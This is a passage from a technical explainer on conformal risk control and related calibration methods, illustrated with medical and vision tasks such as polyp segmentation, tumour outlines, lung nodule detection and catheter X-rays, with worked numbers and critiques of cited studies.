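|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | no threshold passes |
| 100 | 0.0910 | no threshold passes |
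| 1,000 | 0.0991 | 0.0661 |
| 10,000 | 0.0999 | 0.0893 |

The margin below α shrinks in proportion to 1/n in conformal risk control and 1/√n in risk-controlling prediction sets. A guarantee in expectation can also be derived from a high-probability one, but the result is more conservative. If the risk is at most 0.1 − δ with probability 1 − δ, and never above 1, then its average is at most 0.1. With the simple Hoeffding bound and 1,000 photographs, however, even the best choice of δ allows a calibration loss of only about 0.044.

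### The risk of one deployed threshold

The actual risk of the archive's single threshold can exceed the target, as with the nine skin photographs. Exceeding the target remains common even with far more calibration cases.

For plain coverage, the exact distribution across calibration sets is known. In the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos and colleagues derive it by replacing each score with the share of the population that scores no higher. If the scores have a continuous distribution, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model. When the threshold is the k-th smallest of n calibration scores, its coverage is the k-th smallest of their shares. For n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, k is 901, and the coverage follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution, with a mean of 90.01% and a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. About 48% of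 calibration sets lead to coverage below 90%, but only about 2% to coverage below 88%. Halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many calibration cases.

To have 90% confidence that the coverage is at least 90%, a user must aim about 1.3 standard deviations higher. With the exact binomial bound, this reduces the number of accepted misses by only 12 in 1,000. The gap between 0.0991 and 0.066 in the table is almost three times as wide because the simple Hoeffding bound is loose. This gap therefore overstates how much a high-probability guarantee must reduce the number of accepted misses.

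*Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2023) describes how badly an average guarantee could serve a single user. If 10% of calibration sets lead to prediction sets that always miss, and the other 90% lead to sets that never miss, the average miss rate is exactly 10%, but one user in ten has a useless system. The paper proves that something close to this can happen with full conformal prediction, a variant that refits the model for every possible answer instead of setting calibration cases aside.

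This can't happen with split conformal prediction if the draws are independent. Bian and Barber cite a 2012 result by Vladimir Vovk that the miss rate of the deployed threshold is at most α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ, where the square-root term is again the Hoeffding margin. For 1,000 cases, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.134. The scanning argument from the polyp example gives nearly the same limit for the share of missing labels under conformal risk control, 0.0991 + 0.034, or about 0.133. The average guarantee therefore also provides a high-probability guarantee, though at a weaker level. This protection is lost if the data are exchangeable but not independent.

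Snell and Griffiths (2025) measured the trade-off on MS COCO in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, following a worked example by Angelopoulos and Bates with a target of 10%. They calibrated on 1,000 photographs and tested on another 3,952 in each of 10,000 random splits.

| Method | Splits with a risk above the target | Labels per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 43.76% | 2.93 |
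| Risk-controlling prediction sets (simple Hoeffding bound) | 0.0% | 3.57 |
| Snell and Griffiths's rule | 5.11% | 3.04 |

With the Hoeffding bound, the archivist would have to check 22% more labels than with conformal risk control. The third rule adds only 4% and keeps the share of splits above the target near its intended 5%. Conformal risk control gives each calibration loss, and the assumed worst loss B, a weight of 1/(n + 1). In the third rule, Snell and Griffiths treat these weights as uncertain. They draw many random sets of weights from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which doesn't depend on the model or the data, and choose the smallest λ at which the weighted sum of the losses is at most α in 95% of the draws.

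The theorem for the Bayesian rule bounds a posterior probability, for any prior, rather than the frequency of failures over calibration sets, though the two nearly agreed in this test. When data are scarce, the extra confidence requires a mean risk much further below the target. In a simulation with ten calibration cases and a target risk of 0.4, conformal risk control had a mean risk of 0.336 and exceeded the target in 21% of trials. The Bayesian rule exceeded it in only 0.1% of trials, but its mean risk was 0.176, less than half the target.

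### Results on photographs, polyps and categories

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested conformal risk control on three vision tasks, with 1,000 random splits for each. For MS COCO, they calibrated a network called TResNet on 4,000 photographs and tested it on 1,000. The polyp task used the same model, PraNet, and the same numbers of calibration and test images as the 2021 experiment on risk-controlling prediction sets. With a target risk of 0.1, the mean risk was 0.0996 for MS COCO and 0.0987 for polyps, so the method used nearly all of the permitted risk in both tasks.

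The polyp loss counts missed pixels over the whole image, whereas the 2021 loss averaged over the polyps. The same target of 10% therefore gives small polyps less protection.

The third task used ImageNet photographs, whose categories form a tree up to 14 levels deep. As λ rises, the answer moves up the tree, for instance from a breed of dog to dogs in general. The loss is 0 if the answer includes the true category. Otherwise, it is the number of steps in the tree between the answer and the nearest category that includes the true one, divided by 14, so the target of 0.05 allows an average error of 0.7 steps. After calibration on 30,000 photographs, the mean risk was 0.0499. A fourth task, question answering, also had a mean risk just below its target.

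The standard deviations across the splits were 0.0052 for MS COCO, 0.0114 for polyps and 0.0011 for ImageNet. These overstate how much the true risk varies between thresholds, because the choice of test images also adds variation. For MS COCO, about four fifths of the variance should come from the 1,000 test photographs. By a rough calculation, the standard deviation of a threshold's true risk is only about 0.002 on MS COCO, with 4,000 calibration photographs, and about 0.0075 on polyps, with 1,000.

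### Other limits with the same rule

An archive that wants to avoid missing most of a photograph's labels can instead use a loss that is 1 if the set misses more than half of them and 0 otherwise. This loss is also monotone, and α now limits the share of photographs for which the set misses more than half of the labels.

The archive can also impose several limits at once, such as 10% for all labels and 2% for a few important categories. It computes a threshold for each limit and uses the largest. Raising λ never increases a monotone loss, so every limit still holds on average, and the archive doesn't need to correct for the number of limits.

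Angelopoulos and colleagues also bound the risk when new photographs come from a different distribution than the calibration photographs. The bound is α plus B times a sum with one term for each calibration photograph. Each term is the total variation distance between the distribution of that photograph and that of the new one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. The sum grows with the calibration set, so the bound soon becomes useless. With 1,000 photographs and a distance of 0.001 for each, the sum is 1 and the bound is α + B. If the user knows how the mix of inputs has changed, a weighted version of the rule can restore the original guarantee.

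### Spending the unused risk

With few calibration cases, the term B/(n + 1) can use up much of the permitted risk. For n = 50 and B = 1 it is about 0.0196, so a target of 0.02 leaves almost nothing for actual errors. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) replaces B with a limit that may depend on λ. This helps when cautious sets can't have a large loss, but not when the loss is the share of missing labels, since a photograph might contain a single object that the model gives almost no probability.

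*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to use risk that would go unused under any choice of limit. It starts from an exact test of whether a rule is valid. For any n + 1 labelled cases, the test sets each one aside in turn, chooses the threshold from the other n, and records the loss on the case set aside. The rule controls the risk for all exchangeable data if and only if these n + 1 losses never add up to more than (n + 1)α. For many groups of cases, the sum is less than (n + 1)α, and the difference is unused risk.

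Their method, called recertification, divides the unused amount equally among the n + 1 cases. The true answer for the new case is unknown, so the method computes the unused amount under each possible answer. It then lowers the threshold as far as it can without raising the loss by more than the new case's share under any answer. The losses for each group still add up to at most (n + 1)α, so the new threshold is valid.

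Bai and Ramdas illustrate this with two kinds of case. A case of kind H has a loss of 1 − λ, and a case of kind L has half that loss. With n = 2 and α = 0.5, the losses of the two calibration cases and the new case may total at most 1.5. Suppose both calibration cases are L. Standard conformal risk control requires (1 − λ) + 1 ≤ 1.5, which gives λ = 0.5. Since no loss can exceed 1 − λ, the constant 1 can be replaced with 1 − λ, which lowers λ to 0.25.

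Suppose the new case is H. Setting H aside leaves two L cases, so λ is 0.25 and the loss on H is 0.75. Setting either L aside leaves H and L, for which the improved rule chooses λ = 0.4, and the loss on L is 0.3. The three losses add up to 1.35, which leaves 0.15 of the budget unused, or 0.05 for each case. The loss on H may therefore rise to 0.80, which corresponds to λ = 0.2. If the new case were L, even λ = 0 would stay within the budget, so H determines the result. Further rounds bring λ down towards 0.125. For convex losses such as these, repeated rounds lead to a rule that no other valid rule can improve on by being less cautious for one calibration set without being more cautious for another.

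The main experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes that form 20 groups of five. Depending on the classifier's confidence, the answer was a single class, a group of five or all 100 classes. The loss was half the number of levels the answer would have to move up to include the true class. With 50 calibration images and a target of 15%, 500 rounds of recertification reduced the mean set size from 10.77 to 8.92 classes (17%), while the risk rose from 14.21% to 14.95%. The mean size fell from 19.40 to 17.03 at a target of 10%, and from 55.06 to 51.58 at 2%.

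These averages are a poor measure of the work on a typical image. At the 15% target, the standard method already gave a single class for 86.3% of the images. About one image in ten must have received all 100 classes to bring the mean to 10.77. The fall to 8.92 has the same effect on the mean as giving a short answer for two more images in every hundred. A reviewer would notice few changes, but each would save a lot of reading.

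The sets are smaller because the method makes more errors, though still within the limit, so they are no better for a user who would prefer the lower error rate. The gain also depends on having few calibration cases. With the 4,000 photographs of the MS COCO test, conformal risk control leaves at most about 0.0005 of the risk unused, so recertification could hardly change the sets. Trying every possible answer would also be a problem there, since 80 categories allow 2⁸⁰ sets of true labels. On CIFAR-100, 500 rounds took up to 138 milliseconds per image, but the first 50 rounds achieved at least 95% of the gain.

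### Training the model for its threshold

A sharper rule helps little if the model ranks candidates badly, so Yeh and colleagues change how the model is trained. Ordinary training aims for accurate probabilities on all pixels of an image, regardless of the threshold that calibration will later choose. Their method, conformal risk training, includes the calibration step. It splits each small batch of training images in two, uses conformal risk control to choose a threshold on one half, and adjusts the model to reduce false positives at this threshold on the other half.

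This adjustment has to account for how the threshold changes with the model. For the FNR, the threshold on the scores always equals the model's score for the pixel at which a stricter threshold would break the limit, so it changes exactly as that score does. After training, a fresh calibration set determines the final threshold, so the guarantee holds even if the training doesn't help.

Yeh and colleagues tested this on polyp images with PraNet, using ten random splits into calibration and test images. The table gives the false positive rate, the average share of healthy pixels that the model marks.

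| Target for the FNR | Original PraNet | After further ordinary training | After conformal risk training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.841 | 0.811 | 0.465 |
| 0.05 | 0.524 | 0.580 | 0.385 |
| 0.10 | 0.256 | 0.293 | 0.152 |

The measured FNR was close to the target in every case. Yeh and colleagues report that false positives fell by 23–42% on average, although the averages in the table imply a reduction of 27–45% compared with the original model. Further ordinary training made little difference, so the improvement comes from the new objective.

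At the strictest target, the original model marks 84% of the healthy tissue, which barely helps a doctor decide where to look. Even after conformal risk training, it marks nearly half. At a target of 10%, the original model marks about a quarter of the healthy tissue, whereas in the 2021 experiment the marked area was on average about as large as the polyps. The 2021 experiment rescaled the scores, which may explain part of the difference.

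The new training also made the model's probabilities less accurate. Their cross-entropy, a standard measure of error, rose from 2.8 to between 5.8 and 11.9, so they would be less useful to a doctor who wants to see how confident the model is about each spot. Yeh and colleagues trained a separate model for each target, so a hospital that later wanted a stricter limit might have to train again to keep the full benefit.

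## Tumour outlines with few false pixels: losses that rise and fall with set size

A surgeon who works from the outline of a tumour needs to know how much healthy tissue lies inside the outline and how much tumour lies outside it. A limit on the false negative rate (FNR) addresses only the missed tumour. The false discovery rate (FDR), here the average share of marked pixels that are healthy, measures how much healthy tissue the outline includes. People who examine candidates one by one, such as biologists working through the results of a protein search, also want a low FDR, because they spend time on every false candidate.

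The guarantee of conformal risk control does not extend to the FDR, because the share of false pixels is not monotone in λ. Suppose an image has five pixels, which are tumour, healthy, tumour, tumour and healthy from the highest score to the lowest. They enter the set in that order as λ rises.

| Pixels marked | Share of tumour missed | Share of marked pixels that are false | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
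| 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The share of missed tumour never rises, but the share of false pixels rises, falls and rises again. The intersection over union (IOU), in the last column, also changes direction. It is the number of pixels in both the set and the tumour divided by the number in at least one of them.

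Marking the whole image brings the FNR to zero, but the safe choice for the FDR is to mark nothing, since an empty set contains no false pixels. A user who limits the FDR therefore wants the largest λ that meets the limit, so that the set misses as little tumour as possible.

Dai, Luo and Li (2025), in *Statistical Management of the False Discovery Rate in Medical Instance Segmentation*, state that the share of false pixels never rises with λ, and they apply the ordinary rule of conformal risk control to that share. The five-pixel example contradicts their premise, so the guarantee they state does not follow from the theorem for monotone losses. They tested two models on MRI images of brain tumours, with 512 images for calibration and 512 for testing in each of ten random splits. The mean FDR stayed below the target of 0.25, but this shows only how two models behaved on one collection of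 images.

### How the guarantee can fail

The last step of the proof for monotone losses assumes the loss never rises between the ideal threshold and the higher one that the rule computes, so this step fails if the loss can rise again.

Angelopoulos and colleagues showed in 2022 how badly it can fail. In their counterexample, λ has N + 1 possible settings. The largest setting always has a loss of 0. At every other setting, each case has a loss of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of its loss at the other settings. The true risk is thus p everywhere except at the largest setting. Conformal risk control chooses the smallest setting that looks good on the calibration cases, and with enough settings, one of them will look good by luck. If q is the probability that a given bad setting passes, the resulting risk is

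p × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

With nine calibration cases and α = 0.2, a setting passes if its calibration losses add up to at most 1. If p = 0.5, a bad setting passes with probability 10/512, or about 2%. With 100 bad settings, at least one passes 86% of the time, and the risk is 0.43, more than twice the target. If p = 0.9, a bad setting passes only about 8 times in 100 million, but 50 million bad settings would still bring the risk to about 0.89. Taking p close enough to 1 and N large enough brings the risk as close as we like to the largest possible loss.

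The example depends on having many settings and few calibration cases. With p = 0.5 and 100 bad settings, increasing the calibration cases from nine to 15 reduces the risk to about 0.15, below the target. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, showed that in general the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings. The problem is also much milder for images than in the counterexample, because two neighbouring thresholds mark almost the same pixels. A thousand thresholds therefore give far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky result.

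### Replacing each loss by its worst value

The 2022 paper also contains a simple repair. It replaces each case's loss at λ with the largest loss that the case has at λ or any larger threshold:

L̃(λ) = the supremum of L(λ′) over all λ′ ≥ λ

The new loss is monotone and never smaller than the original, so running conformal risk control on it keeps the average of the original loss at or below α for any number of exchangeable cases. For the FDR, where the smallest sets are the safe ones, the new loss is the maximum over all smaller sets instead.

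In the five-pixel example, the repair changes the shares of false pixels from 0, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.40 to 0, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50. One high-scoring healthy pixel keeps the loss at 0.50, however many tumour pixels follow. If the highest-scoring pixel of an image is healthy, the new loss is 1 for every non-empty set. If this happens in a quarter of the images, any threshold that marks at least one pixel in each of those images has an average new loss of at least 25%. It would then miss an FDR target of 20% even if its actual FDR were 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore recommend the repair only for losses that are already nearly monotone.

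A milder variant first averages the losses over the calibration cases, then takes the supremum of the average curve. Bumps at different points on the individual images' loss curves then partly cancel out. However, the theorem for this variant is weaker, because it bounds the risk only in the limit of an infinitely large calibration set.

### Learn then Test

In *Learn then Test* (2021), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues had already used a different method, which treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test. It keeps the original loss and gives a high-probability guarantee.

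1. Choose α, δ and a finite list of N thresholds.
2. For each threshold λ, set up the null hypothesis that it is unsafe, meaning R(λ) > α.
3. Compute a p-value from the calibration losses. If the threshold is unsafe, this number must be at or below any level u with probability at most u.
4. Apply a correction for multiple testing, so that the probability of rejecting even one true null hypothesis is at most δ.
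5. Use any threshold whose null hypothesis the test rejects.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple p-value for losses between 0 and 1. If the average calibration loss R̂ is below α, it is

p = exp(−2n(α − R̂)²)

and otherwise it is 1. This p-value is at most δ exactly when the simple Hoeffding upper bound is at most α, so a single test amounts to the same check as in risk-controlling prediction sets. Only the treatment of many thresholds is new.

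The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, N. Each unsafe threshold then passes with probability at most δ/N, so the probability that any of them passes is at most δ. Fixed sequence testing tests the thresholds in an order chosen before anyone looks at the calibration data. It uses the full δ for each test and stops at the first failure. As in the scan for risk-controlling prediction sets, it can accept an unsafe threshold only if it accepts the first unsafe one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds even if the loss is not monotone.

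Suppose a hospital has 500 calibration images and wants an FDR of at most 0.2 with 90% confidence. It considers five thresholds, so the Bonferroni level is 0.1/5 = 0.02. The fixed sequence starts with the smallest sets.

| λ | Average FDR in calibration | p-value | Bonferroni (level 0.02) | Fixed sequence (level 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.002 | accept | accept |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.082 | – | accept |
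| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.027 | – | accept |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.202 | – | stop |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 1 | – | not tested |

Bonferroni accepts only λ = 0.3, while the fixed sequence reaches 0.5. With the sharper Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which the paper uses, Bonferroni would reach 0.5 and the fixed sequence 0.6.

A hump in the curve can reverse the ranking of the fixed sequence and Bonferroni. If the average loss had been 0.16 at λ = 0.4 and 0.13 at λ = 0.5, the fixed sequence with the simple p-value would have stopped at 0.4 and accepted only 0.3. Bonferroni would have accepted 0.5, whose p-value would be 0.007. A compromise is to start the sequence at several places and divide δ among them.

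With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted threshold is safe. The hospital can therefore use the same calibration images to choose among them, without further correction. For the FDR, it would normally choose the largest accepted λ.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on MS COCO, with 4,000 photographs for calibration and a list of 1,001 thresholds. Under the simple Hoeffding bound, Bonferroni would raise the required margin below α from 0.017 to 0.034, but the difference in practice was small. In a run with an FDR limit of 0.5, the median set had five labels with Bonferroni and six with the fixed sequence (more is better). They also tried a bound that holds for all thresholds at once, which Bates and colleagues had expected to need for such losses. In a simulation with a V-shaped risk, 5,000 cases and a target of 0.2, no threshold passed under this bound, while some passed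 under both testing methods.

The same framework can limit false and missed pixels at the same time. A threshold then counts as unsafe if it breaks either limit, and its p-value is the larger of the two limits' p-values. If the model is too weak to meet both limits at any threshold, the method will usually return no threshold, so users can find this out before they rely on the outlines.

The largest test of this kind used an object detector with three adjustable settings and three requirements. The detector had to find and correctly classify at least half of the objects (recall), reach an average overlap of at least 50%, and give each detected object a set of labels that contains the right one at least 75% of the time. Spurious detections counted against the last two. With 3,000 photographs for calibration, the detector met all three requirements. Recall and overlap were well above their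 minimums because the procedure chose the smallest label sets first and improved the other two only afterwards.

### Stable rules

A high-probability guarantee requires a margin below α, and until recently no comparable method could control a non-monotone loss on average without distorting the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that stability can replace monotonicity. A rule is stable if removing one case from its data hardly changes the loss on that case.

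Stability compares two average losses on the same n + 1 labelled cases. The first comes from removing each case in turn, as in the validity test of Bai and Ramdas, and recording its loss at the threshold the original rule gives for the other n. The second is the average loss over all n + 1 cases at the threshold a reference rule gives for the full set. The original rule is β-stable if the first average is, in expectation, at most β higher than the second.

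Suppose the cases are exchangeable, neither rule depends on their order, and the reference rule has an expected loss of at most α − β. Then the original rule, calibrated on n cases, has an expected loss of at most α on a new case. The proof uses only the fact that the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Conformal risk control with a monotone loss has β = 0, so the theorem reduces to the 2022 guarantee.

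The value of β depends on the shape of the risk curve. For independent draws, a grid of thresholds and a setting at which the loss is always 0, Angelopoulos proves that the risk exceeds α by at most an amount of order 1/√n, ignoring logarithms. This holds for any loss between 0 and 1. A much better rate holds if the loss changes smoothly and the average curve crosses α at a clear angle. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of λ, and the curve has a slope of at least s at the crossing, then

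β = L / (s(n + 1))

Removing one case shifts the average loss by at most 1/(n + 1). The crossing point therefore moves by at most 1/(s(n + 1)), and the loss changes by at most L times that distance, which gives β = 0.008 when L = 2, s = 0.5 and n = 500. For the FDR, the curve must also stay clearly above α for all larger sets. If it fell almost to α again at a much larger set, removing one case could make the threshold jump there.

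Users rarely know L or s, so Angelopoulos estimates β by the bootstrap, drawing n + 1 cases with replacement from the calibration set, making the comparison in the definition, and averaging the result over many draws. The user then runs the rule at α − β instead of α. No theorem yet shows that this estimate is large enough, so the guarantee is no longer strict.

The tumour experiments used the polyp images and PraNet, the model from the earlier tests. With 500 calibration images, the rule chose the largest sets whose average share of false pixels was at most α. The estimate of β was about 0.00007, far too small to matter. Over 100 random resamplings, the correction barely changed the results, and Learn then Test with δ = 0.1 was more conservative than the rule with or without it. The ordinary rule is thus nearly as safe for this loss as for a monotone one. The same smoothness may explain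 why the FDR reported by Dai and colleagues stayed below its target.

For overlap, the rule picks the threshold with the lowest average of 1 − IOU on the calibration images, and the user sets no target. Stability ensures that the expected loss on a new image is at most β above the loss at the best possible threshold. The estimate of β was 0.000056. This guarantee covers only the choice of threshold, so if the model outlines tumours badly, even the best threshold will give poor overlap.

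The loss was less smooth in a third experiment, where a classifier answered only when its confidence passed a threshold meant to make 90% of its answers correct. A person would handle the other photographs. With 1,000 calibration photographs from ImageNet, β was 0.006. The uncorrected rule ended slightly below 90% accuracy and the corrected one slightly above.

### A correction for the number of thresholds

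Aldirawi and colleagues do without the bootstrap. They assume independent draws, losses between 0 and B, and a grid of m thresholds whose last, safe setting has a true risk of at most α. The ordinary rule then has an expected loss of at most α + D, where

D = B√( ln(2m) / (2n) ) + B / (2√( 2n ln(2m) ))

D is an upper bound on the expected value of the largest gap, over all m thresholds, between the calibration average and the true risk. The chosen threshold has a calibration average of at most α, so its true risk can exceed α by no more than the largest gap. For an exact guarantee, the user runs the rule at α − D, which requires the safe setting to have a true risk of at most α − D.

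For 100 thresholds and B = 1, D is 0.056 with 1,000 cases, 0.018 with 10,000 and 0.008 with 50,000. Doubling the number of thresholds hardly changes D. For the 500 polyp images, a grid of 100 thresholds would give a D of about 0.08, which is more than a thousand times the bootstrap estimate of β and would lower a target of 0.1 to 0.02.

This large gap comes from protecting against every possible loss. Aldirawi and colleagues prove that for some losses the ordinary rule exceeds α by an amount of order √(ln m / n), so no general correction for this rule can shrink faster. As in the 2022 counterexample, their proof uses losses that are independent from one threshold to the next. For smooth losses they prove a bound of order √(ln n / n), however fine the grid. This is weaker than the 1/n rate from stability, but it does not require a clean crossing. They also give a version of D that depends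 on the variance. With 5,000 cases, 200 thresholds and a standard deviation of at most 0.1 at every threshold, D falls from 0.027 to 0.005, but the user has to know the limit on the standard deviation in advance.

One test of the new correction used an object detector on MS COCO. The loss weighted the share of missed objects by 0.65 and a penalty for returning more than three detections by 0.35. The target was 0.33. Each of 3,000 random splits used 2,500 photographs for calibration and 800 for testing. The ordinary rule exceeded the target in about 48% of splits and returned 5.1 detections per photograph. Replacing each loss by its worst value reduced the share of splits over the target to about 2% but raised the number of detections to 12.6. The new correction exceeded the target in about 1% of splits and returned 8.7 detections.

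The ordinary rule is meant to control only the average risk, and its mean risk was close to the target, so the 48% doesn't mean that it failed. The exact guarantee for the corrected rule doesn't seem to apply here, because α − D is about 0.29 by the formula, while the estimated risk at the safe setting was 0.32.

In a simulation with ten possible labels, the corrected rule never exceeded the target in 400 repetitions, while the ordinary rule exceeded it in 10.5% of them. The corrected rule also returned the smallest sets, with an average of 0.64 labels compared with 1.26 for the ordinary rule. The loss did not penalise missed labels, so an empty set was the safest answer. Aldirawi and colleagues count the small sets as an advantage, but a person looking for the true labels would probably prefer the ordinary rule's longer list.

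### Which method to use

| Method | Data | Other requirements | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-value losses | exchangeable | a setting that is safe for every case | average risk at most α |
| Learn then Test | independent draws | none, but it may accept no threshold | risk at most α with probability 1 − δ |
| Stability correction | exchangeable | a valid β, in practice a bootstrap estimate | average risk at most α |
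| Correction by D | independent draws | a setting with a true risk of at most α − D | average risk at most α |

A hospital that wants a high-probability guarantee should use Learn then Test, which can also limit missed and false pixels together. Fixed-sequence testing works better when the FDR tends to rise with set size, apart from small bumps. If the FDR curve may have a large hump, it is safer to start the sequence from several points or use a Bonferroni correction.

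If an average guarantee is enough, the hospital can plot the average calibration loss against λ. If there are a few hundred images, the curve is smooth and crosses the target once, and a bootstrap estimate of β is far below α, the stability correction has almost no effect on the result. If the curve comes close to the target in two distant places, that is a reason not to rely on the correction.

The correction by D suits users who need a strict proof that covers the average loss and have many thousands of cases. With 1,000 cases and 100 thresholds, it lowers the target by 0.056. Under the simple Hoeffding bound, Learn then Test with δ = 0.1 lowers it by 0.059 with Bonferroni and 0.034 with a fixed sequence. For most users with that much data, Learn then Test therefore offers more protection for a similar or smaller reduction in the target. Worst-value losses are worth trying when the calibration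 set is small and the loss almost never reverses direction, because their guarantee is exact at any sample size.

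## Lung nodules for a radiologist to check: what a recall target costs

A pulmonary nodule is a small, roughly round spot in the lung. Most nodules are harmless, but some are early cancers, so radiologists search for them in CT scans, which show the chest as a stack of cross-sections. A detector can first mark places for the radiologist to check. In *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024) calibrated such a detector to miss at most 10% of the nodules per scan on average. The share of missed nodules is a monotone loss, so the ordinary rule of conformal risk control applies. The rule does not limit false marks, and in one test the detector made more than a hundred per scan.

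### Boxes, nodules and misses

The detector is a neural network from MONAI, an open-source project for medical imaging. It covers the scan with a dense grid of overlapping boxes and gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1 that it contains a nodule. Hulsman and colleagues keep at most the 100,000 most confident boxes, then drop any that overlap heavily with a more confident box or lie outside the lungs. The prediction set consists of the remaining boxes with a confidence of at least 1 − λ.

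The loss is the share of a scan's nodules that no box in the set touches. Any overlap counts because a radiologist needs only the rough location. This lenient rule also ensures that the largest set touches every nodule, so the loss can reach zero. The leniency matters little for a set of four boxes, but with a hundred boxes, some may touch a nodule by chance, and a radiologist may dismiss a box that counts as a success.

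The matching also affects the false positive count. Each nodule is paired with only one box, so a second box on the same nodule counts as a false positive.

Radiologists call recall "sensitivity", and studies of nodule detectors usually compute it over all nodules together. Suppose a detector finds nine of ten nodules in one scan and one of two in another. Its pooled recall is 10/12, or 83%, but its average recall per scan is 70%. Hulsman and colleagues use the average per scan, which gives a patient with one nodule as much weight as a patient with ten.

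The share of nodules missed is undefined for a scan without nodules, so they included only scans with at least one. Giving nodule-free scans a loss of 0 would have weakened the guarantee. If half of all scans had no nodules, an overall false negative rate (FNR) of 10% would allow an FNR of 20% in the other half. Leaving these scans out avoids this problem, but the false marks on them then go unmeasured, and those marks may be a large part of the review burden in a screening programme.

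### Four definitions of a nodule

The scans came from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 CT scans that four radiologists each examined. At least one radiologist marked 2,669 spots as nodules of 3 mm or more, but all four agreed on only 928 of them. The detector was trained on 601 of the scans, which contained nodules that at least three radiologists had marked.

Hulsman and colleagues formed four overlapping test collections from the other scans. The collections differ in how many radiologists had to agree before a spot counted as a nodule. They split each collection in half at random 10,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. For comparison, they used a fixed confidence cut-off of 0.5, as a hospital might if it installed the detector without calibrating it.

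| Radiologists who agree | Scans | Recall at cut-off 0.5 | False positives per scan | Recall after calibration | False positives per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 277 | 71.3% | 1.7 | 90.7% | 118.4 |
| at least 2 | 197 | 83.4% | 2.1 | 90.7% | 14.2 |
| at least 3 | 98 | 90.3% | 1.7 | 91.4% | 2.3 |
| all 4 | 83 | 90.6% | 2.0 | 91.4% | 2.8 |

Calibration met the 90% target in all four collections. The small overshoot is expected because, with 49 calibration scans, the rule allows the losses to add up to at most 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4, an average of 0.082 per scan.

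In the last two collections, the fixed cut-off also reached 90%, probably because the nodules resembled those in the training data. Calibration added the guarantee there but changed little else. In the first collection, the fixed cut-off left 0.65 nodules per scan unmarked, or about two nodules for every three scans. Calibration reduced this to 0.21 but added 117 false positives per scan, about 265 for each extra nodule found. In the second collection, it added about 87 false positives for each extra nodule found.

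The sets varied widely in size. On average, a set had 118 boxes, two of them correct. If all sets were alike, about 2% of the boxes in each would be correct, but the average share was 11%. Many sets must therefore have been much smaller than the average, and some much larger.

Hulsman and colleagues also tried the usual method, which picks the cut-off that finds 90% of the pooled calibration nodules, without correcting for sample size. In the first collection it gave a recall of 89.7% with 46.6 false positives per scan. Raising recall from 71.3% to 89.7% added about 2.4 false positives per scan for each percentage point, and raising it one more point, to 90.7%, added 72. The curve of recall against false positives rises steeply, then bends and becomes almost flat. A recall of 90% falls before the bend for nodules on which three radiologists agree, but well past it when a mark from one radiologist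 is enough.

### Why a useless set can still be valid

Conformal risk control includes as many boxes as the target requires. If a faint nodule has a confidence of 0.02, a set that includes it must also include every blood vessel and scar with a higher score. The guarantee holds even if the scores are random, but the set would then need about 90% of all boxes if only one box touched each nodule. The radiologist would have to search nearly the whole lung, as she would without the detector.

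Faint nodules are also the ones radiologists disagree on. *Tri-Reader* (Tushar and Lo, 2026) tested a newer system on Portuguese scans. The system gave nodules marked by three radiologists an average confidence of 0.94, compared with 0.77 and a much wider spread for nodules marked by only one.

In a randomised trial in Seoul, described in AuntMinnie's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time*, radiologists took 172 seconds to read a scan without AI. If they needed 1.5 seconds to dismiss each false mark, dismissing 118 would take about as long. Training the detector for its threshold, as Yeh and colleagues did for polyps, might reduce the number of false marks.

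### Catheters: a system that clears nothing

In a second case, almost every image still goes to a specialist. Hospital patients often have tubes in the windpipe, stomach or a large vein, and doctors check the tubes' position on a chest X-ray. In *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays*, Hui (2025) trained a model on a public collection with eleven possible findings per image. Seven of these findings, such as a misplaced breathing tube, count as critical. For each finding, the prediction set can contain "present", "absent", both or neither. Hui used conformal prediction with separate thresholds, aiming for 99% coverage when a critical finding is present and 90% otherwise.

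Of 2,958 test images, 2,675 (90.4%) went to specialist review because the system was uncertain about a critical finding. It flagged another 281 as urgent and cleared none as normal. Only 23% of the individual sets contained both answers, but one uncertain critical finding is enough to send an image to review. If each of the seven critical findings were uncertain 23.5% of the time, independently of the others, 85% of images would have at least one uncertain finding.

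Hui stresses that the system made no "high-risk mispredictions", in which it confidently declares a type of tube normal although something is wrong with it. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system cleared no images and so couldn't have wrongly cleared a dangerous one. It could still have made this error for a single tube on an image that went to review anyway, but that didn't happen in the test.

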